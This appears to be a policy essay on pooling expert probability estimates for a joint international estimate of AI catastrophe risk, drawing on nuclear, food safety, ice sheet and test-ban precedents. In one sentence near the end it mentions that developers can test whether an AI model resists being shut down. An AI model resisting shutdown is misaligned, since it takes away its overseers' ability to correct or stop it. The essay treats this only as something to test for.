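The logarithmic pool multiplies the experts' odds together, so if one expert gives a probability of exactly 0%, the pooled estimate is also 0%, even if the other 39 experts say 50%. This happens however small her weight is, as long as it is positive. Similarly, one answer of exactly 100% makes the pooled estimate 100%. If one expert says 0% and another says 100%, the result is undefined.

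Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, avoid the problem by defining the logarithmic pool only for experts who give every outcome a probability above zero. Organisers could enforce this by replacing zeros with a small number, but the number they choose may determine the result. Suppose ten of country A's experts had answered zero. If every expert has equal weight, replacing each zero with 0.01% gives a combined estimate of 0.18%, while replacing it with one in a billion gives 0.01%. Few people can tell whether their own belief is closer to 0.01% or one in a billion. Asking the ten what they meant would be better, since some will have rounded down and others will believe the event is impossible.

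The linear pool has the opposite weakness, because high answers dominate it. In the example, country B's ten experts contribute 97% of the linear pool's 2.6%. If one of them changed their answer from 10% to 90%, the linear pool would rise from 2.6% to 4.6%, while the logarithmic pool would rise only from 0.32% to 0.36%. If one of country A's experts changed their answer from 0.1% to one in a billion, the linear pool would barely change, but the logarithmic pool would fall to 0.23%.

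Neither change would affect the median. An expert whose estimate is already on the side of the median she favours can't move it further by exaggerating. This makes the median attractive for a panel whose members may have instructions from home. But the median resists exaggeration because it doesn't reflect how worried the minority is. If country B's experts all said 99%, the median would still be 0.1%.

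### Splitting the event

Suppose organisers divide catastrophe into two routes, misuse and loss of control, and treat them as mutually exclusive. One expert puts misuse at 9% and loss of control at 1%, and another reverses those figures, so both put the total at 10%.

The linear pool gives each route 5%, which again adds up to 10%. The logarithmic pool starts with the geometric means, which are 3% for each route and 90% for no catastrophe. These add up to 96%, so the analyst divides each by 0.96 and gets 3.125% for each route. The combined probability of catastrophe is therefore 6.25%, although both experts said 10%. If the organisers had asked only about catastrophe as a whole, the logarithmic pool would also have given 10%.

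The linear pool preserves marginalisation, which means the total is the same whether the analyst combines the experts' detailed answers and then adds them up, or adds up each expert's answers and then combines the sums. Dietrich and List point out that this protects a panel from an organiser who adds or removes events to change the result. With a logarithmic pool, an organiser could lower the total by splitting catastrophe into routes on which the experts disagree.

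The median estimates for separate routes to catastrophe may not add up to the median for catastrophe as a whole. If each of three experts gives 8% to a different route and 1% to each of the other two, the median for every route is 1%, which makes a sum of 3%, but the median for catastrophe as a whole is 10%.

A linear pool satisfies marginalisation only if each expert has the same weight on every question, which is awkward for a panel that mixes specialists. Suppose a virologist gives a biological catastrophe 10%, a cyber catastrophe 2% and no catastrophe 88%, while a security researcher gives 2%, 10% and 88%. The combined probabilities would be 10%, 10% and 88%, a total of 108%, if we followed each expert on her own subject, even though doing so seems sensible.

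### New evidence that everyone sees

Suppose every expert agrees that a published test result is ten times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that is not. The analyst can update each expert's estimate and then combine them, or combine the estimates first and then update the result. A method of combining estimates has a convenient property, which statisticians call external Bayesianity, if both orders give the same answer.

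With one country, one vote, the two orders give these results:

| Rule | Before the test result | Update, then combine | Combine, then update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 5.05% | 26.8% | 34.7% |
| Logarithmic pool | 1.04% | 9.5% | 9.5% |

The logarithmic pool gives the same estimate whether the test result is published before or after the panel meets, because a result that multiplies every expert's odds by ten also multiplies their geometric mean by ten. The median does too on a yes-or-no question with an odd number of experts, since the evidence does not change the order of their answers. Under the linear pool, somebody who controlled when the result was published could shift the estimate by eight percentage points. Dietrich and List count this opportunity for manipulation against the linear pool.

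*Opinion Pooling* (Elkin and Pettigrew, 2025) partially defends the linear pool, arguing that new evidence also tests the experts, so those who thought it more likely should gain weight. Suppose the test result had a 50% chance of appearing in a world heading for catastrophe and a 5% chance otherwise. Country B's experts would then have given it a 9.5% chance, and country A's about 5%. If the analyst adjusts the weights in proportion to these probabilities, country B's share rises from 50% to 65%, and the combined estimate is 34.7% whether the analyst pools before or after updating on the result.

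This is sound probability theory, but it would be hard to defend in a negotiation. The two governments would have agreed to equal votes, and they would lose that equality after the first significant news.

### Why no rule keeps every property

Statisticians have looked for a rule without such faults for decades, and Genest and Zidek (1986), in *Combining Probability Distributions*, were already able to fill a critical survey with the proposals. The trouble is that the desirable properties conflict. János Aczél and Carl Wagner, and separately Kevin McConway, proved around 1980 that only linear pools have both of the following properties when there are three or more possible outcomes:

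- If all the experts agree, the combined estimate is the one they agree on.
- The combined probability of an event depends only on the probabilities the experts gave to that event.

The second is equivalent to marginalisation. Albert Madansky showed in 1964 that a linear pool is sure to give the same answer whether the estimates are combined before or after updating on new evidence only if a single expert has all the weight. As Elkin and Pettigrew explain, it follows that any rule that respects agreement, marginalises and handles new evidence consistently must adopt one expert's estimates and ignore the rest.

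The theorem applies only to questions with at least three possible outcomes. On a single yes-or-no question, the logarithmic pool has all of these properties, and its remaining problem is the zero veto, where one expert's estimate of zero makes the pooled estimate zero. The conflict returns when organisers ask about separate routes to catastrophe or several levels of harm, as most serious studies do.

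Even a longer list of properties would not settle the matter, because some of them are not obviously desirable. One is that events every expert considers independent should stay independent in the combined estimate. Suppose both countries' experts consider a cyber catastrophe and a biological one independent, with country A's experts giving each a probability of 0.1% and country B's giving each 10%. The linear pool, with one vote per country, gives each event 5.05%, but if one happens, the probability of the other rises to 9.9%. This rise can be defended, because the first catastrophe would be strong evidence that country B's experts were right.

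Dietrich and List conclude that the choice of pooling method depends on what the combined number is for. They think the linear pool can be justified as a fair representation of the group's opinions, but not as the best use of its evidence. If the experts all have the same evidence but interpret it differently, the logarithmic pool is easier to justify. A joint panel of rival countries needs both fairness and accuracy, which is one reason its organisers will find it hard to choose.

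### When to push the estimate further

Extremising means moving a combined estimate closer to 0% or 100%. A common method is to raise the combined odds to a power greater than one. With a power of 1.5, the 1.04% in the example becomes 0.11%, and the two governments no longer have to act.

In some cases, there is a good argument for making the combined estimate more extreme than the average. Elkin and Pettigrew describe a doctor who is 97% confident about a dose and learns that an equally qualified colleague is 96% confident. Averaging the two would make her less confident, which would be odd. If they checked the dose separately, they have better evidence together than either has alone.

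The argument also has some support from forecasting research. Roopesh Ranjan and Tilmann Gneiting proved in 2010 that a weighted average of different, well-calibrated forecasts can't itself be well calibrated. In 2014 Jonathan Baron and colleagues reported that averaged forecasts of world events matched the outcomes better when pushed towards 0% or 100%.

For AI catastrophe, the right correction to the combined estimate depends on how much of the experts' evidence overlaps and what they believed before they saw it, and organisers will rarely know either.

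| What lies behind the two answers | Correct combined estimate |
|---|---|
| Both interpreted the same evidence in the same way | 10% |
| Both began at 1%, and each saw separate, independent evidence | 55% |
| Both began at 30%, and each saw separate, independent evidence | 2.8% |

In the second row, each expert's evidence multiplied her odds by 11, from 1:99 to 1:9. Together, the two pieces of evidence multiply the odds by 121, to 121:99. In the third row, both experts saw reassuring evidence, so the group should be more reassured than either of them.

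Raising the odds to a power greater than 1 lowers a 10% estimate, which makes sense if the experts started at 50% and revised down after seeing evidence. Almost nobody starts at 50% for AI catastrophe. If the experts started at 1%, their evidence moved them up to 10%, and the method should raise the estimate further instead of lowering it.

Shared information makes extremising wrong even when the starting point is known. By the final round of a Delphi or IDEA study, the experts share much of their evidence, and extremising would count it several times. In a forecasting tournament, analysts can find a suitable power by testing several on questions that have already been settled, but no such questions exist for catastrophes. A joint panel should leave extremising out unless its members hold separate evidence that they can't disclose, such as secret test results. Even then, asking each expert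 how far and in which direction that evidence had moved her estimate would help more.

### The case against combining

Keith (1996), in *When is it appropriate to combine expert judgments?*, doubted that analysts should usually combine experts' estimates. Writing about climate change, he argued that the share of experts who hold a view is not the probability that the view is correct. In the two-country panel, three quarters of the experts say 0.1% because the organisers invited 30 people from one country and 10 from the other, and those numbers do not affect the actual risk.

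The objection is strongest when experts disagree about how the world works. If they all used the same model and made small independent errors, averaging would cancel some of the errors. But if country A's experts think AI systems will remain tools and country B's think they will pursue their own goals, no expert believes the combined estimate of 2.6%. That figure is a weighted average of estimates based on two incompatible theories, at least one of which is badly wrong.

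M. Granger Morgan, who worked with Keith on interviews of climate experts, takes a similar position in *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making for public policy* (2014). He advises analysts to work through the decision separately with each expert's judgments and see whether the experts' disagreement changes the decision. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion and a safety measure would halve its probability. The measure is worth $5 billion according to country A's experts and $500 billion according to country B's. If it costs $1 billion, it is worth adopting on either group's estimate, so analysts don't need to combine the two.

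If the measure costs $50 billion, the disagreement matters. The usual reply to Keith and Morgan is that the government must now decide whether to pay, and either choice implies a judgement about whether the probability is above or below 1%. Refusing to calculate a combined figure leaves the weighting to whoever makes the decision, probably in private. An advantage of the linear pool here is that its expected loss is exactly the weighted average of the experts' expected losses. With equal weights, the measure is worth about $129 billion under the linear pool, so the government should pay, but $16 billion under the logarithmic pool, so it should not.

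Governments need to make a decision, but they can make one without combining the estimates into one number. They could agree to act if either country's median estimate exceeds 1%, or only if both do. The first rule is more cautious about catastrophe and the second about cost. Both are easier to explain than a geometric mean of odds.

Elkin and Pettigrew discuss a more formal alternative, in which the group's opinion is a range of probabilities. For the two-country panel, the range is 0.1% to 10%. A group with that opinion would pay at most $1 for a ticket worth $1,000 if catastrophe occurs, and would sell one for no less than $100, so no member would think the group had made a bad bet. The range handles new evidence well because each end can be updated separately, and the whole range falls to zero only if every expert says zero. But it doesn't show whether the risk exceeds a limit of 1%,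 and one expert with an extreme estimate can make it too wide to be useful.

In *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, Morgan also warns against treating elicitation as a cheap alternative to research. Separate estimates help researchers more than a combined one because they show which disagreements are worth the cost of an experiment.

### Two panels on the same earthquakes

The argument over whether to combine estimates has a close precedent in nuclear safety. In 1886 an earthquake wrecked much of Charleston, South Carolina. Nearly a century later, the US Geological Survey reconsidered how likely such an earthquake was elsewhere along the eastern seaboard, where many nuclear power plants stood. Two institutions then estimated the danger to plants east of the Rocky Mountains: the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, working for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and the Electric Power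 Research Institute (EPRI), which the power companies fund.

The records contained too few large eastern earthquakes to calculate the risk, so both studies relied on experts. Livermore questioned its experts individually, while EPRI organised its experts in teams. According to the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, the two studies ranked the plants in roughly the same order. But their mean annual probabilities of severe shaking at a given plant differed greatly, with Livermore's consistently higher.

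The medians were much closer. In a 1992 standard for its nuclear sites, the US Department of Energy (DOE) put the typical gap between the two studies' medians at a factor of about 1.2. The means differed much more because Livermore's experts expressed far greater uncertainty, and a mean of numbers of very different sizes depends mainly on the largest.

Livermore's results, particularly for plants built on rock, were extremely sensitive to the answers of a single specialist in how shaking weakens with distance, whom the documents call "expert 5". In an invented example, if four experts put the annual probability of severe shaking at 1 in 100,000 and a fifth puts it at 1 in 1,000, the mean is about 1 in 4,800. That is about 21 times the median, and the fifth expert's estimate accounts for 96% of the mean.

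Expert 5 may still have been right. If he had noticed something the others missed, the mean was the only statistic that gave his judgment much weight. But a regulator would want to know that the safety case for a power plant depended on one man's judgment, and the mean alone would not have shown this. The Department of Energy's working group advised against using either study's mean as the single estimate of the hazard.

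Researchers at Livermore eventually traced the disagreement to the way the studies had elicited the experts' answers, though outsiders might have suspected that each institution had found what its sponsor wanted. Livermore's first investigation had blamed technical choices, such as the smallest earthquake each study counted and whether it allowed for local soil. The National Research Council observed that this explained how the answers came to differ but not why competent people had chosen such different inputs. Once the researchers took the elicitation methods into account, the gap in the means shrank from factors of ten or more to small factors.

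This precedent is encouraging for AI, but it is also a warning. If an American panel and a Chinese panel produced very different risk estimates, the gap might come from their procedures rather than their members' beliefs. Before the two governments argued over whose experts were right, they would need to ask both panels the same questions in the same way.

### Representing the range of defensible views

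The dispute led the regulator, the Department of Energy and EPRI to sponsor a Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), originally to reconcile the two studies. When Livermore's researchers found the cause, the committee turned to writing a procedure that would prevent a similar dispute. Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues (1997) published the result in *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*. It followed four years of deliberation, according to Hanks, Abrahamson and colleagues (2009) in *Implementation of the SSHAC Guidelines for Level 3 and 4 PSHAs*.

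The current version is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (2018). Under these guidelines, a study should represent the "center, body, and range of technically defensible interpretations". The centre is the best estimate, the body is the shape of the distribution around it, and the range extends to the most extreme values that someone could defend on technical grounds.

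In the version of the procedure that American plants now generally use, a small team of evaluators does this over three workshops. Specialists present the available data at the first, and scientists who favour rival models defend them against questions at the second. The team then builds its own model, giving each defensible theory a weight and a written justification, and presents it for criticism at the third. A separate panel of reviewers follows the work throughout and must confirm that the team considered all the relevant views and documented its reasons.

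The team does not poll the scientists and average their answers, so a theory with one able defender may receive more weight than one with ten followers. This partly answers Keith's objection. Under the guidelines, the team should also leave out any view it finds indefensible rather than include it with a token weight to appear inclusive. Even a small weight on a very high value can dominate a mean, as the earthquake dispute showed.

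The Commission admits that no quantitative test can prove that a study has captured the right range. Such a test would make the procedure unnecessary, but without one, confidence has to come from the reviewers and the documents. The method has nonetheless spread to Canada, Switzerland, South Africa, Spain and Japan, and operators of American nuclear plants used it to reassess their earthquake risk after the Fukushima disaster.

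When the National Research Council reviewed the original recommendations, it praised the workshops and suggested that combining opinions by judgment might be at least as valid as using a formula. It was less sure that experts could assess the views of an entire scientific community, as the committee asked them to.

That doubt is more serious for AI. Seismologists who disagree about the eastern United States still share a theory of earthquakes and largely agree on what would count as a mistake. AI researchers disagree about whether loss of control is even a meaningful possibility. An evaluating team that judged country B's theory indefensible would report 0.1%, and one that dismissed country A's would report 10%. The power to exclude a view is then as strong as the zero veto, though the team has to give its reasons. A joint AI exercise could borrow the workshops, written justifications and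 independent reviewers, but it would need evaluators and reviewers from both countries, and a rule that a view can be excluded only if members from both sides agree.

### One number, separate distributions or both

The organisers of a joint exercise can publish the results in three ways.

| What they publish | In the two-country example | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| A joint number | 1.04%, for instance | Governments can compare it with a limit | It conceals a hundredfold disagreement |
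| Separate national distributions | 0.1% and 10% | Readers can see who disagrees and by how much | Each government may simply cite its own |
| Both | 0.1%, 10% and 1.04% | Readers can check how far the number depends on the rule | Newspapers will probably report only the number |

Separate distributions are more informative than separate averages. Each country's experts would give estimates ranging from near zero to well above 10%, and the gaps measured between countries so far are small compared with the disagreement within them. Showing only the averages would hide that disagreement and make each average look like a national position. Labeling results by country may still do some harm, because experts who know their answers will be labeled this way may think more about how those answers will look at home.

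Dividing the answers by theory might be more useful. The organisers could show one curve for experts who expect AI systems to develop goals of their own and another for those who do not, each including experts from both countries. If the experts disagreed mainly by theory, the governments would have a scientific question to investigate together. If they still disagreed mainly by country after discussing the same evidence, the governments would have reason to ask whether their experts had been free to say what they thought.

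Publishing both the joint number and the distributions seems the best choice, provided that the organisers fix the rule and the weights before anyone answers. Otherwise they could pick whichever of the figures from 0.1% to 5.05% suited them. They should also publish the results under the other rules, which takes little work once they have the answers. If the limit were 6%, every combined figure in the example would fall below it, and the governments could accept the verdict without agreeing on a formula. If the limit were 1%, the verdict would depend on the formula, and the organisers should report that the experts' answers do not settle whether the risk exceeds the limit.

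## Joint expert judgments that governments have used or disputed

Governments have relied on joint expert judgments before, though never about AI catastrophe. Three of the cases below are structured elicitations on nuclear accidents, foodborne disease and melting ice sheets. The fourth is a 1958 conference where delegations of scientists negotiated over how to detect nuclear tests. It is the only case in which the experts' governments were military rivals.

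### Nuclear accidents

By 1990, American and European researchers had each built a computer program that estimates the harm from a nuclear accident. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission sponsored MACCS, and the European Commission sponsored COSYMA. Both programs need hundreds of inputs that are hard to measure, such as how fast radioactive iodine settles on grass. In earlier studies, the developers had mostly chosen the uncertainty ranges for these inputs themselves, although the inputs came from many sciences outside their own.

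In 1991 the two commissions decided to jointly ask specialists instead. Goossens, Harper and colleagues (2000) explain in *Expert judgement for a probabilistic accident consequence uncertainty analysis* that a joint study gave access to more experts and was expected to be more acceptable, both technically and politically.

Project staff drew up a long list of candidates from the scientific literature and nominations. Selection panels in the United States and Europe then judged their CVs by the same criteria, largely those in Cooke's procedure, and picked 68 people for eight expert panels. The first two expert panels covered how radioactive material spreads through the air and settles on surfaces. They had 16 experts from nine countries, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

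The organisers asked 1,920 questions, all about quantities that an experiment could in principle measure. One question in Goossens and Cooke's *Expert judgement elicitation on probabilistic accident consequence codes* asks for the concentration of a substance at five distances downwind, given the wind speed and other conditions. The programs use more abstract inputs, which analysts later worked out from the answers, so an expert could take part without trusting either program.

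At a first meeting, the experts practised stating probabilities and went through the questions. They then had six to ten weeks to prepare, using whatever methods they liked. Most panels met again to explain their approaches without revealing their numbers, and each expert then gave 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles in a private interview. The food chain had separate American and European panels instead of a mixed one, and they answered some different questions, because farming differs between the two regions (Jones, Ehrhardt and colleagues, 2001, *Probabilistic Accident Consequence Uncertainty Assessment Using COSYMA*).

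Cooke and Goossens (1999), in *Procedures Guide for Structured Expert Judgment*, recommend publishing the experts' names and answers but letting only qualified reviewers see who gave which answer. They imagine a toxicologist at a drug company who, when asked to put his name to a number, replies that anyone who wants the company's view should ask its president. Staff at AI companies would have the same worry about being taken to speak for their employer.

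One member of the deposition panel was identified only as Expert A, but a colleague could probably work out who it was, because Expert A based the estimates on their own earlier publications. Expert A also warned that predicting even the median accurately "stretches and exceeds predictive capabilities", but answered the questions anyway.

**Equal or performance weights.** The sponsors gave every expert on a panel the same weight. Goossens and Cooke call this a "programmatic decision", made largely to keep different scientific approaches in the result. In *TU Delft expert judgment data base*, Cooke and Goossens (2008) classify it as political consensus, in which organisers typically invite equal numbers of experts from each interested group and weight them equally. They contrast this with rational consensus, in which the parties commit, before anyone knows the result, to a method that tests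 the experts.

The decision had a measurable cost, because most of the panels had also answered seed questions. These are the calibration scores of the combined answers under each set of weights:

| Subject | Seed questions | Equal weights | Performance weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread through the air | 23 | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| Settling in dry weather | 14 | 0.001 | 0.52 |
| Settling in rain | 19 | 0.001 | 0.25 |
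| Transfer to farm animals | 8 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Transfer through soil and plants | 31 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Radiation dose inside the body | 55 | 0.11 | 0.85 |
| Early health effects | 15 | 0.07 | 0.23 |

With equal weights, three of the seven combined answers scored 0.001 or less, compared with one under performance weights. The comparison favors performance weights because they were tested on the same questions used to set them, but a score of 0.001 is poor regardless.

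Performance weights would have caused a political problem instead. For dry-weather settling and for farm animals, they put all the weight on one expert, so the joint transatlantic estimate would have been a single scientist's opinion. For soil and plants, neither set of weights could produce a good estimate, because all four experts had done badly. Cooke and Goossens attribute this to bad luck and the small panel.

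**Results and use.** The study produced a library of probability distributions rather than a single figure. One question was what share of people would eventually die of cancer after receiving one gray, a high dose, within a minute. The combined median was about 10%, with a 90% interval from 3.5% to 28%. For thyroid cancer alone, the median was 0.06% and the interval ran from 0.000007% to 7%, a factor of about a million. Weighting the experts equally contributes to such wide intervals. For leukaemia, Goossens, Harper and colleagues show that eight experts gave similar medians, but two of them largely determined the lower end of the combined range.

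Both sponsors used the answers. The Europeans combined the experts' answers and ran them through the COSYMA program to find out how uncertain its predictions were and where more research would help. One reviewer objected to combining the answers first and wanted a separate run for each expert. Jones and colleagues tried this on part of the food-chain analysis and got results very similar to those from the combined answers.

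In the United States, Sandia National Laboratories' *Cassini Spacecraft Uncertainty Analysis Data and Methodology Review and Update/Volume 1* used the study to revise the risk analysis for Cassini, a plutonium-powered spacecraft that left for Saturn in 1997. In 2013 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Synthesis of Distributions Representing Important Non-Site-Specific Parameters in Off-Site Consequence Analyses* turned the experts' answers into inputs for research on severe reactor accidents.

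The 2013 analysts kept equal weights, saying they had no basis for considering one expert more credible than another, although the seed questions had provided such a basis for most of the panels. The analysts also had to assume endpoints for many distributions, because most panels had given no values beyond the 5% and 95% quantiles. They halved the 5% value and doubled the 95% value, which roughly matched the limits given by the few experts who had stated them.

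Two omissions made the joint work easier. The organisers asked what would happen after a release of radioactive material, but not how likely a release was. In the European analysis, they also left out uncertainty about emergency managers' decisions, such as the level of danger at which to order an evacuation. Jones and colleagues thought elicitation could not quantify this uncertainty, because different managers would choose differently. An AI panel could hardly leave out human decisions, since the chance of a catastrophe depends on what companies and governments choose to do.

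### Foodborne disease

In 2007 the World Health Organization (WHO) set up a group to estimate how much illness contaminated food causes worldwide. Salmonella, for example, can reach a person through food, water, an animal or another person, and medical records rarely show which. The group could estimate total cases from health data, but it needed experts to judge what share came from food.

According to *The Global Burden of Disease Assessments*, the WHO chose the group by issuing a public call for advisers, selecting among them internally and sending the nominations to its Director-General for approval. Its member governments therefore did not make the choice. The group found experts for the elicitation through international networks, asked them to suggest others, and made its final selection based on experience. *World Health Organization Estimates of the Relative Contributions of Food*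 reports that 72 experts took part.

The experts covered 19 hazards, from bacteria and parasites to lead, in 14 subregions of the world. For ten of the hazards, every expert on the panel answered for all 14 subregions, while for the other nine they answered only for the subregions they knew. Interviewers asked them the seed questions by telephone. The experts then estimated the share of each disease's cases that came through routes such as food, water and contact with animals, giving three quantiles for each share.

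The WHO group combined the answers with performance weights, which the nuclear sponsors had avoided. *Evaluation of a Performance-Based Expert Elicitation* found that individual experts were generally less well calibrated than in similar studies, partly because of the constraints of such a large remote exercise. Equal weights gave acceptable calibration but vague answers, while performance weights made the answers more precise without losing calibration.

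The WHO then multiplied the estimated totals by these shares. Suppose a germ causes 10 million illnesses a year in one subregion, and the experts' median estimate of the share caused by food is 40%, with a 90% interval from 20% to 65%. Food would then account for about 4 million of those illnesses, and probably for between 2 million and 6.5 million. By adding up such results, the WHO estimated in 2015 that contaminated food had caused 600 million illnesses and 420,000 deaths in 2010.

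Governments used the totals. In 2020 the WHO's member states, voting in the World Health Assembly, asked for an update, and in 2022 they adopted a food safety strategy that aims to cut foodborne diarrhoeal disease by 40% by 2030. No government appears to have seriously challenged the experts' answers in public, but the estimates did not require any government to close a factory or refuse a shipment.

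It may also have helped that the WHO published results for subregions, not countries. *Attribution of country level foodborne disease to food group and food types* explains that the subregions grouped countries by child and adult mortality, with Ethiopia and Rwanda in one African group and Burkina Faso in another. A regional figure spares each government an embarrassing national one, but it's a poor basis for a national plan. Researchers later ran a separate elicitation for those three countries.

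*Attribution of global foodborne disease to specific foods* (Hoffmann, Devleesschauwer and colleagues, 2017) extended the WHO results to particular foods. Its 13 authors all worked in Europe, North America, Australia or New Zealand, although the burden of foodborne disease is heaviest in Africa and South-East Asia. A government that disliked the results could have objected to the choice of people who wrote the questions.

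### Melting ice sheets

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), through which governments assess climate science, acknowledged in 2007 that its sea-level projections left out rapid changes in ice flow. Jonathan Bamber, a glaciologist at the University of Bristol, and Willy Aspinall, who also worked on the WHO study, tried to account for these changes using Cooke's classical model. They chose the experts without any government's involvement.

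The first results, published in 2013, came from thirteen ice-sheet specialists who answered seed questions and then gave quantiles for future ice loss in Greenland and Antarctica. Their combined estimate, weighted by performance on the seed questions, was that melting ice sheets would raise the sea by 29 cm by 2100, with a 5% chance of more than 84 cm.

Hylke de Vries and Roderik van de Wal reanalysed the same answers in 2015. They objected that the experts disagreed strongly and that the result depended on assumptions the experts had never stated, such as the shape of each distribution. Their own method gave 53 cm instead of 84 cm. Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke defended the original calculation.

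The IPCC's 2013 report gave a likely range of 0.52 to 0.98 metres for the total rise in sea level by 2100 under high emissions. It judged the evidence too weak to attach probabilities to anything higher, so it left the high-end estimates from expert elicitation out of its projections.

Bamber and a larger team, including Aspinall and Cooke, repeated the exercise in 2018 with 22 experts at two workshops, one in the United States and one in the United Kingdom. They published these estimates of the ice sheets' contribution by 2100:

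| Global warming by 2100 | Median | 95% quantile |
|---|---|---|
| 2°C | 26 cm | 81 cm |
| 5°C | 51 cm | 178 cm |

After adding the effects of warmer water and melting glaciers, the team estimated a 5% chance that total sea-level rise in the hotter scenario would exceed about 2.4 metres.

This time the IPCC used the elicitation, but kept it apart from its main result. For very high emissions, the 2021 report gave a likely range of 0.63 to 1.01 metres of sea-level rise by 2100, based on processes in which the IPCC had at least medium confidence. A second projection, labelled "low confidence", added the elicitation and a disputed model of collapsing ice cliffs. The IPCC widened the range to cover these sources instead of averaging them, which raised the upper end to 1.60 metres.

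The IPCC's 2021 summary for policymakers, which governments approved line by line, states that a sea-level rise approaching 2 metres by 2100 cannot be ruled out under very high emissions. Governments could accept that sentence without endorsing the experts' probabilities or agreeing about the ice cliffs. In 2022, US federal agencies included a rise of 2 metres by 2100 among their planning scenarios, drawing partly on the low-confidence projections. It is hard to say how much the elicitation contributed to this, because the ice-cliff model also projected higher sea levels.

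### Detecting nuclear tests

In 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom were considering a ban on nuclear tests, and the Western governments in particular feared secret explosions. President Eisenhower and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed by letter that scientists should first study whether anyone could detect violations. The scientists met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August, as the Conference of Experts.

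The conference was a negotiation, not an elicitation, and each government chose its own delegates. Scientists from the United States, Britain, France and Canada faced scientists from the Soviet Union, Poland, Czechoslovakia and Romania. James Fisk of Bell Laboratories led the Western side, and the geophysicist Yevgeny Fedorov led the Soviet side. The Soviet side also included an experienced diplomat, Semyon Tsarapkin. The participants argued over evidence and drafts until both sides could accept the wording. They did not give private estimates or answer seed questions, and no formula was used to combine their views.

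The hardest problem was telling a small underground explosion from an earthquake. An explosion pushes the ground outwards in every direction, while an earthquake pushes it in some directions and pulls it in others. The first movement recorded at a seismic station can therefore distinguish the two, if the signal stands out from the background noise. Whether an event could be identified depended on how many stations there were and how close they stood.

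The Americans first proposed about 650 monitoring posts, and the Soviets 100 to 110. The delegations settled on a British compromise of 160 to 170 posts on land and about ten on ships. They agreed that this network would identify about 90% of earthquakes as strong as a five-kiloton explosion. That would leave 20 to 100 doubtful events a year, whose sites inspectors might have to visit.

Both sides accepted the report. The day after the conference ended, Eisenhower offered to negotiate a ban and to suspend American tests for a year, and talks opened in Geneva on 31 October.

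The seismic conclusions relied heavily on a single American underground test, a 1.7-kiloton explosion in Nevada in September 1957. The United States carried out several more in October 1958. The new signals were weaker than the experts had expected from explosions of that size, and the first movement was harder to detect. Many more earthquakes would resemble a five-kiloton test than the experts had thought. The American delegation presented the data to the talks on 5 January 1959. It estimated that the network would perform as well at about 20 kilotons as the experts had promised it would at five.

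The Soviet negotiators did not want to reopen an agreed report. They suspected that the Americans wanted more inspections or a way out of a ban. The suspicion was understandable, because the data came from American tests and suited American opponents of a ban. Soon afterwards, Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation calculated that setting off a bomb in a large underground cavity could weaken its seismic signal about 300-fold, which made the network look even less adequate.

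Scientists from both sides met again in late 1959, failed to agree on the seismic evidence and issued separate statements. Eisenhower publicly blamed "politically guided" Soviet experts. By early 1963 the Soviet Union was offering two or three inspections a year, while the United States wanted at least seven. The treaty they signed that summer banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground.

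Measurements eventually resolved much of the technical question. The network built for the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which is still not in force, includes 170 seismic stations, close to the number proposed in 1958. Its instruments, far better than those available in 1958, detected North Korea's first test in 2006, which was probably smaller than one kiloton.

The 1958 experts might have avoided some of the trouble by giving a range instead of a single threshold. If they had put the threshold between 5 and 20 kilotons and agreed in advance to revise it after further tests, presenting the American data would have looked less like going back on an agreement. But a range would have let each government favor a different number, and the talks might never have begun.

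### How far the precedents apply to AI

The four cases differ in ways that matter for a joint estimate of AI catastrophe risk:

| Case | Rivalry between governments | Stakes for governments | Whether anyone can check the answers | Control over selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear accidents | Low | Modest: safety studies and research plans | Often, by experiment | Both sponsors, using common criteria |
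| Foodborne disease | Low | Modest: health priorities | Partly, by studying patients | A WHO group |
| Ice sheets | Moderate: disputes over who should cut emissions | High, but spread over decades | Slowly, by satellite | The researchers |
| Nuclear tests | Very high | Very high: military security | Yes, with test explosions | Each government, for its own side |
| AI catastrophe | High | Very high, possibly within years | Only in parts | Not yet settled |

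The nuclear accident study is the most useful guide to running a joint exercise. Its organisers divided a problem too large for any one expert into questions with precise answers, much as Murray and colleagues did with cyberattacks. Both sponsors helped choose the panels. But the United States and the European Commission were partners, and neither would have gained if the other had overestimated the danger of fallout. The United States and China, by contrast, are competing over AI.

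The WHO had to deal with countries that differed greatly in what their experts knew, as an AI exercise would. But foodborne disease happens every day, so the WHO's experts only had to divide up a total that others had estimated from real cases, whereas AI catastrophe has no such total.

Ice sheets resemble AI most closely in their kind of uncertainty. Specialists disagree about the mechanism, the worst outcomes lie in the upper tail, and governments have to decide before they know who is right. The IPCC's separate low-confidence range would suit AI well because it let governments acknowledge a danger without agreeing on how to quantify it. However, ice follows known physical laws, and satellites measure its loss every year. Ice also does not respond to forecasts, whereas a high estimate of AI risk could lead companies and governments to take precautions that prevent the catastrophe.

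Only the Geneva conference brought together governments that feared each other. As with AI, one side had data that the other could not collect, and a mistake could have weakened either side. Letting each government choose its own experts probably helped both to accept the report in 1958, but it also made it easy to dismiss the other side's scientists a year later. The main difference is that scientists could check the experts' claims about seismic signals with a test explosion. Although developers can test whether an AI model resists being shut down, nobody can stage a catastrophe to check a risk estimate.

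None of these cases involved both a formal elicitation and hostile governments. The elicitations were accepted where the results required little of anyone, so their acceptance is weak evidence of whether seed questions and careful weighting would persuade a government to give up an advantage.

New data undermined the five-kiloton threshold after four and a half months, and a joint estimate of AI risk could go out of date just as quickly.

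## What would make a joint estimate acceptable to rival governments

In 1959, Soviet negotiators objected to new American earthquake data because of where the data came from and whom they helped, not because they had found a mistake in them. A joint estimate of AI risk could meet the same response, so its organisers would need legitimacy as well as good experts. Legitimacy here means that governments accept the procedure as fair, even when they dislike the resulting estimate.

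### Legitimacy, accuracy and usefulness

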